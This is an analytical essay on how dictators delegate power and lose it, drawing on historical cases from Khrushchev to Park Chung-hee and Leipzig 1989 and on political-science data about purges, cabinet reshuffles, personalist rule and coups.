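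The most famous account of the last Merovingian kings comes from Einhard, the biographer of Pippin's son Charlemagne. He describes a long-haired king who sat on the throne and gave ambassadors the answers he had been told to give. Einhard served the family that had replaced the Merovingians, so he had good reason to make them look useless. They really had lost power, but they may have been less ridiculous than he suggests.

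### Khrushchev loses control of the meeting

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader after Stalin, survived an attempt to remove him in June 1957. A majority of the party's Presidium, its top committee, turned against him, but he appealed to the much larger Central Committee, and the army flew in members who supported him.

By 1964 Leonid Brezhnev ran the party's daily business, including much of its patronage. Memorie.al, an Albanian history site, says that two groups had discussed removing Khrushchev since the spring. One formed around Brezhnev, and the other included Aleksandr Shelepin and Vladimir Semichastny, the head of the KGB, the security police. In October, while Khrushchev was on holiday by the Black Sea, his colleagues called a meeting of the Central Committee themselves, and government telephones in Moscow went dead. *Khrushchev in retirement* (Farquharson, 2020) cites the historian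 Roy Medvedev, who says that this was the first such meeting in ten years called without Khrushchev's knowledge and consent.

By handing over the running of the party and his own security, Khrushchev had given up the means he had used to save himself in 1957. *The Soviet Union under Brezhnev* argues that the political elite wanted secure jobs after Khrushchev's constant reorganisations. Brezhnev became party leader, but according to a CIA study, Shelepin and another party secretary, Nikolai Podgorny, seemed to hold more actual power in the first months. Brezhnev pushed Podgorny out of the secretariat in December 1965 and worked to neutralise Shelepin.

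The colleagues who ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 let him retire, just as he had spared those who tried to remove him in 1957. This resembles the merciful pattern in Egorov and Sonin's theory, although Khrushchev had helped bring about Lavrenty Beria's execution in 1953.

### A spy chief at dinner

On 26 October 1979 Kim Jae-gyu, the director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA), shot dead South Korea's ruler, Park Chung-hee, at a private dinner. He also shot Cha Ji-cheol, the head of presidential security. R7's *Por que Coreia do Sul voltou a julgar ex-chefe espião*, citing the BBC, says that the two security chiefs had disagreed about pro-democracy protests. Kim advised caution and Cha wanted violent repression. Kim was frustrated that Park sided with Cha, according to the commentary site Blue Roof Politics. If so, Park heard honest advice from his intelligence chief but preferred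 Cha's view.

Park had handed Kim intelligence work and part of his own protection, which gave Kim armed men and personal access to the president. Kim gained nothing lasting from the killing, and the state executed him in May 1980. The killing instead benefited Chun Doo-hwan, another delegate, who commanded the military security service investigating Park's death, as Shorrock (2022) notes in *Jimmy Carter, the Assassination of Park Chung Hee, and the Pusan-Masan Uprising*. The investigation gave Chun a pretext for arresting his superior, the army chief of staff. He ordered the arrest for alleged involvement in the assassination when he staged a coup on 12 December, according to Kim Sue-young (2010) in *US Expressed Deep Regrets Over 1979 Coup*.

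It remains unclear whether Kim wanted power for himself. Two days after the killing, the American Embassy in Seoul (1979) reported that the ambassador did not know whether the killing had been a well-planned coup. In 2025 the Seoul High Court ordered a retrial after finding that investigators had tortured Kim, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Court orders retrial of ex-spy chief who assassinated Park Chung Hee* (2025).

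Prosecutors at the retrial argue that Kim meant to declare martial law and set up a revolutionary committee. His lawyers reply that he told his aides only 30 to 40 minutes beforehand (Seo, 2026, *Verdict in Kim Jae-gyu's retrial due in December*). They also say that he never mobilised the KCIA to seize power, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews. This is a good argument that Kim had no careful plan for a takeover, but he may have planned one badly. The court has set its verdict for 16 December 2026.

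### The march in Leipzig

In October 1989, armed men under Erich Honecker of East Germany let a forbidden march go past, as Hertle (1999) recounts in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* ("Police methods can no longer deal with this phenomenon"). On 8 October Honecker ordered regional party chiefs to prevent further unrest. For the next day's demonstration in Leipzig, the authorities assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret police and factory militiamen. They planned to keep a march from forming and, if that failed, to split it up and arrest the leaders, but more than 70,000 people marched.

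Honecker's officials had enough information. The police had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators, and a live television link, without sound, showed the crowd to the interior ministry in Berlin. But Honecker had delegated the use of force and needed thousands of people to carry it out. Only one militia battalion arrived at full strength. Five other militia units had between 40% and 58% of their men, and the rest had stayed at home or joined the demonstrators.

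Accounts differ on who backed down. Hertle says that at 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister's approval to protect his own forces instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party chief, then ordered the forces not to act unless attacked. Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, from a museum in the city, says that Honecker could not be reached by telephone and that the acting party secretary revoked the order independently. Both accounts may be partly right, since the police and the party had separate chains of command. In Hertle's version, however, a minister in Berlin shared responsibility for the retreat, so it was not just local disobedience.

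Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, had even less influence on the outcome. Hackenberg had phoned to ask him whether to break up the march at the main station, but by the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed it. Krenz's supporters later credited the outcome to his personal intervention, a claim the Los Angeles Times (1989) called controversial.

The local officials in Leipzig avoided responsibility for a massacre. Honecker's power could fail there without anyone wanting his job, because his officials only had to decide that carrying out the plan was worse than abandoning it. Krenz replaced Honecker on 18 October, according to the BBC's *East Germany 1989*, though the protests were only one of Honecker's problems.

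### Loyal delegates and missing papers

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how dangerous delegation usually is. Park ruled with the help of the KCIA for 18 years before one of its directors killed him. Mayors of the palace likewise served Frankish kings for generations before one of them took the throne. Suppose 100 rulers each give an intelligence chief armed men and regular access, and five are killed by their chiefs. A historian who studies only those five will conclude that the arrangement is deadly, even if rulers without such a chief fall more often.

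Loyal delegates leave fewer records of their choices. A conspirator may leave a trial transcript or a memoir, while a security chief who considered a plot and rejected it has good reason to keep quiet. Historians can therefore explain more easily why Semichastny joined the plot against Khrushchev than why another security chief stayed out of one.

The people who do explain themselves often have something to gain. Parker says in *Philip II of Spain* that perhaps the most damning contemporary account of Philip came from Antonio Pérez, a minister who had fallen from power. Historians could check such stories better after 1844, when Spain opened the state archive at Simancas. The archive holds many documents with Philip's comments in the margins, according to the New York Review of Books. Much of the evidence about Kim Jae-gyu comes from a military trial that followed torture, and the lawyers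 still dispute how reliable its records are.

A ruler's working habits also affect which records survive. Philip and the Qing emperors wrote on their papers, and Stalin wrote long letters while on holiday. Hitler mostly gave his instructions aloud, through Lammers and later Martin Bormann, so historians may underestimate how often he intervened. Kershaw acknowledges Dieter Rebentisch's finding that Hitler was far more involved in civilian affairs than historians had once thought, though usually because a favoured subordinate had prompted him with one-sided information.

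## Data on purges and reshuffles across dictatorships

Political scientists have counted removals and transfers across many dictatorships to learn how often rulers purge or reshuffle their delegates and what usually happens afterwards. Their counts depend heavily on how they define a purge.

### What counts as a purge

A quiet retirement is much harder to classify than the execution of a general for treason, which is clearly a purge. Suppose a 68-year-old defence minister resigns, citing his health, and never holds office again. He may be ill, the ruler may have told him to go, or he may have wanted to leave before the government fell. Newspapers may well print the same official reason in all three cases.

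*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) counts the removal of an officer or security minister as a purge only if he was a popular rival, a critic of the ruler's policies or a suspected plotter. It excludes people dismissed purely for incompetence. Because rulers often claim that the people they purge are incompetent or corrupt, Sudduth's later article, *Purging Militaries* (2021), includes all forced removals, even forced resignations, and records the apparent reasons so that other researchers can exclude some. It covers 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders in 116 countries between 1965 and 2005. It counts a defence minister's departure only if someone reported that the ruler forced him out.

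Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, use a stricter definition, under which an official must be expelled from the country's main ruling body and lose all his other leading posts, so they would not count the minister's resignation as a purge. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (2023), they also tried adding forced resignations, which raised their number of purges from 31 to 36.

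Baturo and Olar (2026), in *Reshuffles or Dismissals?*, use yearly cabinet lists, which show who held each post but not why anyone left. They count ministers who leave the cabinet for good as dismissed, whatever the reason, and those who leave and later return as reshuffled. By this rule, Zaire's foreign minister Nguza Karl-i-Bond counts as reshuffled, even though he was sentenced to death in 1977 before getting his old job back in 1979. Baturo and Olar report that their main results don't change if they count these temporary departures as dismissals.

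| Study | Whom it covers | What it counts | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudduth | Military and security officials under 438 rulers, 1969–2003 | Removals for political reasons | At least once in 10% of rulers' years in office |
| *Purging Militaries* | The same kinds of officials under 566 leaders, 1965–2005 | All forced removals | At least once a year in 18–26% of countries, depending on the region |
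| Goldring and Matthews (2021) | 572 members of 16 ruling bodies, 1922–2020 | Expulsion from all leading posts | 16% of members |
| Goldring and Matthews (2023) | 289 members of 32 ruling bodies, 1948–2000 | Expulsion from all leading posts | 11% of members |
| Baturo and Olar | Cabinets in 109 countries, 1967–2020 | Leaving the cabinet for good | 22% of ministers in an average year |

The last figure is high partly because it includes retirements and deaths.

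Studies based on news reports can also miss purges altogether. *Purging Militaries* argues that this is less of a problem than it seems, because rulers publicise purges to frighten other officers. This is plausible for a show trial but less so for the quiet removal of a colonel. The dataset also leaves out seven countries for lack of information, and the most secretive rulers may purge differently from the rest.

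### Rulers purge when the army is weak

In Svolik's model, a ruler takes power from his allies by stealth, but Sudduth points out that purges are usually public. Saddam Hussein of Iraq, for example, announced the names of officers he suspected and had them executed in front of their colleagues. The victims' friends see this happening and may strike back. When Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, in 1971, Amin overthrew him. It therefore seems odd for a ruler already in danger of a coup to risk provoking one with a purge.

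Sudduth argues that the ruler waits to purge until the danger of a coup has temporarily passed. If a coup has a 20% chance of success this year and the officers expect that to rise to 50% next year, a purge that cuts next year's chance to 30% still leaves them better off waiting than rebelling now. The ruler can keep purging until next year's chance falls to 20%. If the officers are strong now and expect to be weaker next year, they already have a reason to rebel at once, and a purge would add to it.

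An army is often in this weak position just after a successful coup. Everyone has just seen that enough armed men support the new ruler, so officers who dislike him don't expect others to join them. Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in a coup in 1969 and soon dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them attempted another coup, but other officers refused to join, and Nimeiry's government executed him.

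Sudduth's data fit this argument. Rulers who had taken power by coup were less likely than other rulers to be overthrown in a coup during roughly their first three years, and more likely to purge during roughly their first six. The other rulers purged least just after taking office, when they were most exposed to coups. Sudduth also estimated each ruler's risk of a coup in each year. Rulers purged more often, and removed higher-ranking officers, when that risk was lower than normal for their country.

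Nobody can directly observe an army's ability to stage a coup, so Sudduth estimated the risk from successful coups and from factors such as how the ruler took power, how long he had held it and how much he spent on the army. But new rulers may have been safe in those early years partly because their purges prevented coups.

### Founders and fellow plotters

In an earlier study of which officials rulers purge, Goldring and Matthews argue that people who joined the ruling body when the regime began are especially dangerous to the ruler. These people could bargain for powerful posts because the ruler needed their help. They then filled their departments with their own supporters, and already knew and trusted each other from the struggle for power. People who joined later mostly owed their positions to the ruler.

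| | Founding members | Later members |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 145 | 427 |
| Purged | 46 (32%) | 45 (11%) |
| Of those purged: jailed | 23 | 8 |
| Executed | 2 | 20 |
| Exiled | 9 | 1 |
| Not punished further | 12 | 16 |

Founding members were about three times as likely as other members to lose everything, even after Goldring and Matthews controlled for age, time in office and military background. They found little evidence that rulers purged founders mainly in the early years.

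Goldring and Matthews think rulers imprison founders as a compromise. A founder who stays free can organise a revolt, as Nito Alves did in Angola after President Agostinho Neto removed him as interior minister. An exiled founder can campaign from abroad, and executing him may convince his friends that they are next. The evidence supports this only in part. Rulers clearly jailed founders more often than they executed them, but the preference for prison over exile wasn't statistically clear, and nine of the ten exiles were founders.

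Goldring and Matthews chose the 16 ruling bodies for variety and because enough sources existed, so they are not a random sample. The Soviet Politburo supplied 160 of the 572 people. Repeating the analysis with one body left out at a time gave much the same results. This makes it unlikely that one country produced the pattern, but it can't show whether the pattern also holds in less well-documented dictatorships.

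Their second study covers only regimes that began with a coup. It classifies each official by whether he helped lead the coup, which shows he is willing to overthrow a ruler, and whether he comes from the army or security services, whose help the new ruler needs against rebels and foreign enemies. Among military and security men, rulers purged 17% of the leading plotters and 3.5% of the others. The published totals imply 14 of 82 and 4 of 114. Rulers also purged 14% of the civilians who had not been leading plotters. They purged only one of the nine leading civilian plotters, the group Goldring and Matthews had expected to be in the most danger, but nine people are too few to support any conclusion.

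Iraq fits the pattern, but it also shows that a dictator who purges the leading plotters can still lose power to a minor one. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr took power in a coup in 1968 with two other leading officers, Hardan al-Tikriti and Salih Ammash. He removed both within a few years, partly because Saddam Hussein persuaded him that al-Tikriti was planning a coup. Goldring and Matthews don't count Saddam as a leading plotter, because he had only a small part in the 1968 coup, but he replaced al-Bakr in 1979.

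### Dismissals, reshuffles and losing office

Baturo and Olar study whether a ruler lasts longer if he dismisses officials or moves them to other posts. They follow 402 rulers and 25,745 officials. In the median case, a ruler dismissed about one in seven of his top officials each year and moved another one in seven to a different post. Some much larger changes raise the averages to 22% and 18%. Democratic leaders dismissed more ministers, 32% a year, but a dismissed minister in a democracy can usually find another career and doesn't need to attempt a coup.

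They expect frequent dismissals to hurt a ruler in two ways. Officials who see their colleagues dismissed may move against the ruler before their own turn comes, and frightened officials avoid making decisions. Reshuffles should avoid both problems while still breaking up any support base an official has built.

The results are consistent with this. A ruler's estimated chance of losing office in the following year rises from 6.5% at the lowest level of dismissals to 23.5% at the highest. It falls from 12% at the lowest level of reshuffles to 4% at the highest. These estimates control for the ruler's age, the economy, protests, failed coups and regime type.

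Few rulers go from one extreme to the other, so a smaller change is a more realistic example. For a ruler with 20 ministers and an 8% chance of losing office each year, Baturo and Olar's estimates imply that, if the relationship is causal, dismissing two more ministers every year would raise this chance to about 9.3%, while moving two more to other posts would lower it to about 7%. His chance of lasting ten years would be 38% with the extra dismissals, 43% with no change and 48% with the extra reshuffles. Many rulers would want the additional five points, but for most the extra reshuffles wouldn't change whether they lasted the ten years.

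After a failed coup, dismissals were no longer associated with a higher risk of the ruler losing office, presumably because he was then removing people who really had tried to overthrow him. Reshuffles were associated with an even larger reduction in that risk than usual.

Baturo and Olar also looked for signs of the two mechanisms. Where rulers dismissed more people, coup attempts were more common and income per person was lower, by about 0.8% for each additional tenth of the cabinet dismissed. Reshuffles had no clear relationship with either. But the tables for these results, unlike the main one, don't label the dismissals as coming from the year before. If the dismissals came from the same year as the outcomes, some rulers may have sacked ministers because of a coup attempt or a bad economy.

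A second dataset covers communist Politburos from 1917 to 1991, with sources that record how each member left. Leaders were again more likely to lose office when they dismissed more members, by about 40 percentage points between the lowest and highest dismissal rates, although only 34 leaders lost office in this sample. Baturo and Olar also checked whether members' deaths had the same relationship, which would suggest that they were measuring turnover in general. They found no statistically significant relationship and treat this as reassuring. But the estimate for deaths was almost as large as the one for dismissals (7.3 against 7.5 on the same scale) and much less certain, so the check doesn't rule out much. The Politburo data also include only 25 reshuffles, too few to show whether reshuffles helped the leader.

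### Why Baturo and Olar are cautious about causes

Baturo and Olar say they can't show unequivocally that dismissals and reshuffles affect a ruler's survival, because rulers choose whom to dismiss and when. A strong ruler might be able to keep everyone in government because nobody threatens him. They checked whether signs of strength, such as having founded the country or led a revolution, predicted how rulers managed their officials, and found no clear effect. Their results also held when they compared rulers within the same country.

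Because of how Baturo and Olar code departures, dismissals could predict a ruler's fall even if he wanted every minister to stay. If ministers can see that he is about to fall, some will resign and appear in the cabinet lists as dismissed. Baturo and Olar found that dismissals don't predict whether a ruler dies naturally in office, which they regard as evidence against hidden causes. But ministers abandoning a weak ruler would not make him die any sooner, so this test can't rule out resignations as the explanation.

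Reshuffles have a similar problem, because a minister can return to a ruler's cabinet only if that ruler is still in power. Long-serving rulers therefore have more chances to bring back someone they appeared to have dismissed, which turns the dismissal into a reshuffle in the data. The alternative count largely avoids this by treating every departure as a dismissal. In the original count, rulers who lasted more than ten years dismissed 18% of their officials a year, compared with 32% for other rulers. Their reshuffle rates were much closer, at 20% and 18%. These simple averages suggest that long-serving rulers differ from others mainly in dismissing fewer officials.

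### Two rulers who moved people around

Alexander Lukashenko has ruled Belarus since 1994 and rarely dismisses anyone outright. Baturo and Olar traced what happened to the eight men who headed his security police, the KGB, up to 2020. Two became secretary of the Security Council, one became defence minister, two became ambassadors, two went to run state companies and one retired. Nearly all of them moved to another good job, but none could stay at the KGB long enough to build a personal power base there.

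In August 2020 Lukashenko rigged an election and faced the largest protests of his rule. The only notable defector was a former minister of culture. His officials had failed to foresee the protests, but he moved them to other posts instead of purging them. Baturo and Olar attribute the officials' loyalty to his long record of looking after them. That seems plausible, but Lukashenko also had a large police force and Russia's support, and his officials may have stayed loyal because they expected him to win. Keeping officials who hadn't warned him may have protected him from betrayal without improving his information.

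The KGB chiefs also show how much the count of dismissals depends on the coding. Anyone using only cabinet lists would probably count the ambassadors, the company directors and the retired man as dismissed if they never returned to the cabinet. That would make five dismissals out of eight under a ruler whom Baturo and Olar present as a model of reshuffling.

The political scientist Josef Woldense has studied how Haile Selassie, emperor of Ethiopia until 1974, moved his officials from post to post. Baturo and Olar cite Woldense's work on reshuffling as a response to threats, particularly after a coup attempt. Haile Selassie faced one in December 1960, when the commander of his bodyguard rebelled while the emperor was abroad.

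After a failed coup, a ruler seldom knows everyone who was involved. Suppose he suspects 50 officials, of whom five are guilty. Dismissing all 50 would remove the plotters but give 45 loyal people a grievance. Moving all 50 to new posts would separate the plotters from the troops and friends they would need, and the loyal officials would still have jobs, but the plotters would remain in the government. Haile Selassie, who rotated his officials after a failed coup, ruled for almost 14 more years, until a committee of mostly junior officers and soldiers deposed him. Rotating senior officials could do little to stop a revolt that began in the lower ranks.

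### What purges cost in skill and trust

The main argument for purges is that they stop delegates from building up their own power. *Purging Militaries* offers some evidence for this. About half the leaders who purged their armed forces more than seven times led regimes that other researchers had classified as personalist. Frequent purges may have helped these leaders concentrate power, but leaders who already held it could also purge more safely. The high purge rate among founding members shows that rulers target people who have their own supporters, but not that rulers are safer afterwards.

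Purges also remove competent people. *Purging Militaries* compares how many civilians government forces killed in countries with and without recent purges. Purges of more than 100 people were associated with fewer killings, while purges of top officers made no clear difference. Most victims of the large purges were middle- and lower-ranking officers, who lead troops directly. Those who remained may have been less able to organise violence or less willing to carry it out, and either would leave the ruler with a less effective force.

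Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares the wartime performance of North and South Vietnam, and of Iran and Iraq. Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups promote officers for loyalty, restrict training, centralize command and discourage officers from sharing information. These practices protect the ruler but make the army fight badly. Saddam Hussein relaxed some of them late in the war with Iran, and the Iraqi units he trusted with better training and more freedom fought much better. This is useful evidence because the country and the ruler stayed the same. Purges were only one part of what Talmadge studied, so her cases can't show how much of the damage came from losing experienced officers and how much from poor training or central control.

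The loss of trust is harder to measure. Baturo and Olar cite workplace research which found that people whose bosses threaten to fire them need closer supervision than people who expect rewards. If the same is true of ministers, frequent dismissals also use up the ruler's attention, his scarcest resource. Reshuffles are more reassuring to officials than dismissals, but they waste skill too, because an official who has just learned to run the railways may be moved to fisheries and have to start learning again. Baturo and Olar found no sign that reshuffles reduced national income, though income is a very rough measure of how well officials do their jobs.

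### How selection can produce opposite findings

Sudduth found that rulers purge when they are safe from a coup, while Baturo and Olar found that dismissals are associated with more danger. These findings are compatible because Sudduth explains when political purges of soldiers happen, while Baturo and Olar study what follows all kinds of departures from cabinets. But anyone judging whether purges work has to account for the fact that rulers choose when to purge.

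Suppose the risk of a coup is 2% in a calm year and 20% in a crisis, and that a purge always halves the risk. A researcher who can't tell calm years from crises compares years with purges to years without them.

| When rulers purge | Risk in years with a purge | Risk in years without one | What the researcher concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in crises | 10% | 2% | Purges make a coup five times as likely |
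| Only in calm years | 1% | 20% | Purges prevent 95% of coups |

Both conclusions are wrong. Researchers can correct the error if they know which years were dangerous, so Baturo and Olar account for protests and failed coups. But a ruler may act on a rumour that never reached the newspapers, or on a plot he only imagined.

Findings about coup risk also depend on the comparison. Sudduth found that new rulers who had just taken power in a coup were relatively safe from another one, but Goldring and Matthews cite older research in which a successful coup made further coups more likely for up to six years. Both can be true if countries that have coups are generally unstable, but rulers who come to power by coup in those countries are still safer at first than other new rulers.

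The order of events can also mislead researchers. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire killed or removed his main rivals in his first few years in power, then became famous for reshuffling his cabinet, which he did about 60 times. A year-by-year comparison of reshuffles and survival would attribute his long rule to the reshuffles, although the earlier purges may have made it safe to keep everyone else.

Purges that fail may never enter the data. If a general overthrows the ruler who was about to dismiss him, researchers record the coup but may not record the attempted purge, so purging looks safer than it is. A fairer test would include failed attempts too, but rulers who are planning to dismiss a general try hard to leave no record of the plan.

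## Data on personalist rule and coups

A purge removes particular people, but a ruler who wants lasting control also has to choose their replacements and make sure they answer only to him. Political scientists used to give each regime one label, such as military, party-based or personalist, for as long as it lasted. This missed changes within a regime, because a ruler may begin as one officer among equals and end with nobody able to refuse him. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz therefore measured how personalist each dictatorship was in every year from 1946 to 2010. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should follow this gradual concentration of power in every type of regime, not just dictatorships.

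### Eight questions about a ruler

The measure rests on eight questions, which Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, divide into two groups.

| Security forces | Party and government |
|---|---|
| Does the ruler personally control the security services? | Does high office depend on loyalty to him? |
| Has he created a guard or paramilitary force loyal to himself? | Has he created a new party to support him? |
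| Does he promote officers who are loyal to him or come from his own group? | Does he choose the party's executive committee? |
| Does he jail or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? | Is that committee missing, or does it simply approve his decisions? |

Adding up the yes answers would treat them all alike, although some steps are much more common than others. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, instead treats personal power as a hidden quantity that the answers reveal imperfectly. In this kind of model, the probability of a yes to any one question is

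1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the ruler's unobserved personal power, *b* is the level of power at which a yes is as likely as a no, and *a* is how sharply the question separates weaker rulers from stronger ones.

In an invented example, promoting loyal officers has *b* = −1 and *a* = 1, and creating a personal guard has *b* = 1 and *a* = 2. A ruler with *θ* = 0 then has a 73% chance of promoting loyalists and a 12% chance of having a guard. For a ruler with *θ* = 1, the chances are 88% and 50%. A guard is therefore the better indicator of personal power, because the stronger ruler is about four times as likely to have one but only slightly more likely to promote loyalists. The model estimates *a*, *b* and *θ* together and places each ruler on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 means more personal power than 0.4, but not necessarily twice as much.

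Coders can establish that a ruler created a guard unit or had a general shot. They have a much harder time telling whether a committee approves everything because its members fear him or because they settled matters with him beforehand. Historians still disagree about this in the case of Stalin's Politburo, even though its archives are open.

Two cases suggest what the index can miss. Leonid Brezhnev made none of the eight moves in 18 years, according to Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, although he worked to sideline two rivals. In Iraq, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr's score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 within a year of a failed coup in June 1973, but much of that power was going to his deputy, Saddam Hussein, who replaced him six years later. The index scores the leader and can hardly distinguish his purges from those his deputy is behind.

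### Gaddafi before and after 1975

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in September 1969 with a group of young officers. He governed through a Revolutionary Command Council of twelve, whose membership barely changed for several years. In 1972 he handed the post of prime minister to another member, and in 1974 he gave up his remaining administrative duties to work on revolutionary theory. He stayed commander-in-chief, but his power seemed to be fading.

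In 1975 some members of the council and several army officers attempted a coup and failed. Gaddafi cut the council to five members and abolished it in 1977. He stopped recruiting officers on professional grounds and brought members of his tribe, and later his family, into sensitive security posts. His score rose by 62% around the failed coup. In the 1980s he added armed revolutionary committees and several overlapping paramilitary units, including a brigade under one of his sons.

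Gaddafi held fewer offices after 1974 than before, so a measure based on job titles would have shown him losing power. The eight questions measure his power better because they cover who appoints people and whom the armed men obey.

### Counting coups

Svolik counted the rulers who lost power by nonconstitutional means and found that insiders had removed 68% of them. Newer datasets can't directly update this figure because they count only coups, but they have more detail about who carries them out.

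Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, found seven coups in the last three years of that period. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *Varieties of Coups D'état*, added data on who staged each coup, what they wanted and how they were connected to the regime. Serving members of the security forces took part in over 96% of coup attempts since 1946, and about half of all attempts failed. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, covered 474 coups up to 2020. High-ranking officers led more of them than any other group, but middle- and lower-ranking soldiers led a substantial share, so a ruler who keeps his generals happy may still face a coup.

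Researchers' lists of coups don't fully agree. For failed coups in dictatorships, Powell and Thyne's list and that of Chin and colleagues correlate at about 0.7, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which also records conspiracies that never became attempts, found 47 events to add when it checked its list against theirs.

### Which comes first, the coup or the concentration of power?

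A ruler who concentrates power could make coups less likely to succeed by building a personal guard, but officers who lose influence have more reason to attempt one. In a hypothetical case, officers attempt four coups in every 100 years of rule and two succeed. If the ruler builds a guard and angers the army, attempts might double to eight while the success rate drops to 20%, which gives 1.6 successful coups over the same period. A researcher would conclude that the guard made the ruler less safe if they counted attempts, but safer if they counted successful coups.

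Another difficulty is the order of events, because a dictator's personalism score tends to rise after a failed coup. The score rose by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt and by 0.06 in a year when he survived one. The average estimated score fell slightly over the three years before a failed coup, then rose from about 0.37 to 0.50 in the two years after it. Most of the increase was in control of the security forces, and purges account for only part of it. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda explain that a failed coup shows the ruler he is in danger and, for a while, makes his allies' threat to remove him less believable.

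In Svolik's model, allies rebel when they suspect a grab for power. The slight fall in the score beforehand suggests that, on average, these plotters weren't reacting to a visible grab, though the score wouldn't capture a secret one.

A ruler may also concentrate power before anyone attacks him. Smith (2023) tests the theory that a leader who mainly fears a popular revolt widens the group he depends on, while one who mainly fears a coup narrows it. If this is right, personalist rule will often appear alongside a high risk of coups even where it reduces that risk, because leaders concentrate power when the risk is already high.

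Other conditions also make it hard to tell whether personalism itself keeps rulers in power. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda review research linking personalism to oil income, divided founding groups and foreign protection. Oil money also pays soldiers, and a foreign ally can discourage plotters, so a ruler with both might stay in power for decades even if his personal power contributed nothing.

### Long-serving rulers had more time to concentrate power

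Escribà-Folch and Timoneda also traced the order in which 466 rulers took the eight steps. On the military side, 139 began by promoting loyal officers and only seven began with a purge alone. Those seven stayed in power for 3.7 years on average. Another 29 purged as their second step, typically about six years after the first, and stayed in power for 16 years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that purges have worked better as a second move.

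Much of this difference would appear even if purges had no effect, because a ruler who purges in his sixth year has already survived until then. The average ruler in the data lasts 8.8 years. If the risk of falling stayed constant, a ruler who had survived 5.9 years could expect another 8.8, for a total of 14.7. The purge would then account for only about 1.3 of the 16 years.

The same problem affects the 93 rulers who took none of the steps. Without the two who lasted longest, they averaged 2.7 years in office. Some may have fallen because they didn't concentrate power, but others fell before they had the chance. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda acknowledge that short tenures limit how much a ruler can do. A fairer comparison would follow rulers who had all survived six years, both those who purged at that point and those who did not.

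### Why people who could stop a ruler often don't

Even allies strong enough to resist a ruler sometimes fail to do so. In Indonesia, Suharto gradually turned the army from an equal partner into a subordinate. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) examines why coalitions that could resist don't.

One answer is that each powerful person leaves it to somebody else to confront the ruler. Everyone in the ruling group is safer if the ruler stays constrained, but whoever confronts him takes the risk alone. Suppose each ally gains 10 if the ruler is stopped, whoever confronts him loses 4, and one person is enough to stop him. If there is only one powerful ally, he will act, because he gains 6 overall. With several allies, each will wait as long as the chance that nobody else will act is no more than 40%. The table shows the outcome when all of them reason this way.

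| Allies able to stop the ruler | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |

The argument's numbers are invented, but data on a combined 2,515 years of autocratic rule since 1946 fit it. Officers attempted fewer coups against the ruler where the party was strong, and party leaders attempted fewer where the army was strong. Party leaders attempted more coups where the army relied heavily on armoured vehicles. Such vehicles are awkward to use in a coup, so party leaders may have acted themselves because they could no longer count on the generals to do so.

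Distrust could produce much the same pattern. A general may hold back because he fears the party will side with the ruler, rather than because he expects it to act first. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that allies who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even where he shares power widely. Coups are also only the most visible kind of resistance. A strong party might restrain the ruler in committee, so that the army has no reason to attempt a coup.

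### War and error

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), the political scientist Jessica Weeks studied which autocracies start military conflicts. She found that civilian regimes with powerful elites were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but personalist rulers were. She argues that this is because nobody can reliably restrain or remove them, and because the men who reach such positions tend to be more willing to use force.

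Only the first reason is an effect of personalist rule. If the second explains most of the pattern, an aggressive ruler would start wars with or without a strong party around him. Comparing the same ruler before and after he concentrated power would help separate the two reasons, but Escribà-Folch and Timoneda note that Weeks's index hardly changes during a ruler's time in office. Wright's measure does vary from year to year, and he has used it to study conflict initiation.

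Starting more wars doesn't show that a ruler is misinformed, because he may have less to lose from defeat. Two rulers might both know the odds exactly and each stand to gain 10 from victory. The first would lose 20 if defeated, because his colleagues would remove him, and the second would lose only 5. The first will then fight only if his chance of winning is above 67%, while the second needs just 33%. The second will start more wars and lose more of them without misjudging the odds.

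Concentrated power may well cause errors too. The World (2022), summarising research for a general audience, points out that concentrated power frees a leader to act but can also cut him off from dissenting opinion, a serious liability when he is considering a war. Egorov and Sonin make a similar argument about Putin and Ukraine. But to show that bad information caused such errors, researchers would need to know what a ruler expected before he attacked, and cross-national data don't record that.

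### Assassination and what follows a ruler's fall

An assassination takes far fewer people than a coup, so if a ruler stops his officers from organising, killing him may become the easiest way to remove him. Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief killed him at dinner. But Svolik's count includes few assassinations, so it is hard to tell whether personalist rulers face a greater risk of being assassinated.

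The aftermath of a coup depends partly on who removed the ruler. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz find that coups from above rearrange the ruling group and help to preserve the autocracy, whereas successful coups from below can bring it down and open the way to democracy. If the ruler has badly weakened the party and the army command, rivals who stage a coup from above may find little left to take over.

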